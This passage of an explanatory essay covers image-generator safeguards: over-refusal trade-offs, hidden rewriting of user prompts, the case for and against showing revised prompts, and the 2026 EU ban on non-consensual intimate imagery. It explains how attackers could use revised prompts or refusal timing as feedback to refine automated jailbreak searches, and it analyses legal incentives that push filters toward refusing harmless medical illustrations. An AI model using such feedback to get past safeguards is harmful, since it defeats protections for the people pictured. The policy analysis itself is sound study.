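These are good reasons to allow more, but a narrower rule is harder to enforce. A system that bans all nudity only has to detect it, while one that allows medical nudity also has to tell medical images from sexual ones. Hate symbols require a similar judgement about context. If the classifier can't make these distinctions, the provider must still choose between refusing too much and letting harm through.

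Narrowing a rule also turns some correct refusals into over-refusals, so a provider's policy change can immediately raise the over-refusal rate from low to high even if the safeguards stay the same.

### Showing users the revised prompt

Developers could read DALL·E 3's revised prompts, and through some routes they can still read those for newer models. People who use the web interfaces typically can't, according to Urman and colleagues. The team had planned to study xAI's system, but around March 2026 the company began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt.

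Salvaggio calls hidden rewriting "shadow prompting", after shadow banning, in which a social network lets people post but hides their posts from others. He argues that hidden changes leave users wondering whether the system has censored them and prevent the public from questioning the rules. DALL·E 3's instructions, for example, banned offensive pictures without specifying who had to find them offensive.

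Hidden rewriting can also conceal a model's biases. Salvaggio found that DALL·E 2 would draw men kissing men but refused to draw women kissing women. He suspects that the training data contained so much sexual material about women that OpenAI treated the second request as riskier. The refusal revealed the difference, which would have been harder to find if a rewriter had quietly turned the couple into two friends. Urman and colleagues could trace stereotypes to the rewriters only because they had the revised text.

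The case for keeping the revised prompt secret is that disclosing it would give attackers better feedback. A picture shows whether an attempt worked, but the revised prompt also shows which words the rewriter removed and kept. An automated search could use this to improve every attempt. Villa and colleagues warned that attackers could learn even from how long a refusal takes, and a full revised prompt contains much more information. Disclosure would help attackers most against a system that relies on rewriting and checks the finished picture only weakly.

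The critics accept part of this argument. Salvaggio acknowledges that people who don't know about the rewriting can't adapt to it, but he points out that independent researchers need to probe the system in the same way. Urman and colleagues accept that their published tools could help someone reverse-engineer a rewriter, but they think the benefit of public scrutiny outweighs the risk. Neither work measures how much disclosure raises the success rate of attacks. Measuring this would require running the same search twice on the same system, once with the revised prompts visible and once with them hidden.

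A provider doesn't have to choose between showing everything and showing nothing:

| What the user sees | What an honest user gains | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that a safety rule changed the prompt | Knows why the picture is different | That a rule applied |
| The kind of change, such as "name removed" | Can choose another subject | Which rule applied |
| The full revised prompt | Can find and correct a mistake | Which wording survived |

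A provider could also show users every detail that rewriting added for quality, such as the sunset or the snow, and describe safety changes only by type. The quality details would help a user trying to match a picture a lot and would be of little use to an attacker. Separating the two kinds of change would be difficult when a single model makes both in one pass, because the software would need to identify which words served which purpose. Descriptions of people would be hardest to sort, since OpenAI adds them for both reasons.

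A provider could also let users edit the revised prompt before the system generates the image, as Google did in its web console for Imagen. The provider would then have to check the edited prompt again, because a user could put the removed name back.

For research, Salvaggio adapts three recommendations that Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology made for shadow banning: companies should disclose what they moderate and when, use hidden methods sparingly, and give independent researchers access to data. Vetted researchers could examine full revised prompts without the company publishing them. That access would help with audits like Urman and colleagues', but it wouldn't tell the nurse why her leaflet has the wrong drawing.

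The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for the exact wording of safety changes and weak for everything else. Telling users that their prompt was changed reveals less than an ordinary refusal does, and providers already show refusals.

### The EU ban on intimate pictures

European law now limits how a provider may balance these errors for some images. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the EU's AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.

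According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, the first part of the ban covers realistic pictures, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities. It applies to selling or using a system that creates or alters such material without the person's explicit, informed consent to that specific use.

A drawing of an anonymous torso for a leaflet would fall outside these conditions, because nobody is identifiable. Editing a clinic's photograph of a recognisable patient could fall within them, even for a medical purpose. The patient would have to consent to the generation or alteration itself, not only to being photographed.

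The ban also doesn't cover everything that people have recently complained about in image generators. An edit that puts someone in a bikini doesn't show intimate parts and usually doesn't show sexual activity. Much of what Grok posted around the start of 2026 could therefore fall outside the ban, although other laws or the provider's own rules may still prohibit it.

The provisional agreement of May 2026 gives the best indication of what safeguards providers need. *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that it would ban placing systems on the market to create such content, or without reasonable measures to prevent it. It would also ban organisations from using a system to create it. If the final rules follow this agreement, a general image generator can stay on the market only if its provider has working safeguards.

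"Reasonable" suggests that one picture getting through wouldn't automatically break the law. No known filter catches everything, so requiring perfection would ban every capable image generator. But a provider would struggle to defend leaving a known gap open, or using weaker checks in its app than on its public website. The standard is less clear for downloadable models, because users can delete the safety check that comes with them.

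Because consent isn't visible in a picture, a provider has to either block all sexual pictures of identifiable people or verify consent separately, for example by having the person confirm it through their own account. Verification would require the provider to match faces to identities and store very sensitive records. Many companies will probably find it cheaper and safer to block all such pictures.

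Consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material, but providers will have to show that their safeguards work against it, even though they can't freely use such material to measure a miss rate.

Before the ban, when safeguards missed a harmful image, most of the harm fell on the person pictured. Now the provider also risks a large fine. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, and breaches of that article carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

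A simple formula shows how this could change a filter. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless picture. If the classifier's score *p* is an accurate probability that the picture is prohibited, blocking has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. The best threshold is therefore:

threshold = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a harmful picture is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any picture with an estimated probability of harm above 0.1. If the law makes a miss 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.01, and the filter blocks many more harmless pictures.

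Failing to block a picture has more serious consequences only if the law covers that kind of picture. A provider could therefore use a very low blocking threshold for realistic nudity involving an uploaded photograph and a higher one for drawings of nobody in particular. A single threshold for all nudity would be simpler, but it would block the nurse's illustration because of a rule about photographs of real people. The ban doesn't penalize wrongful refusals, so a cautious company has a legal reason to refuse too much and only a commercial reason not to.
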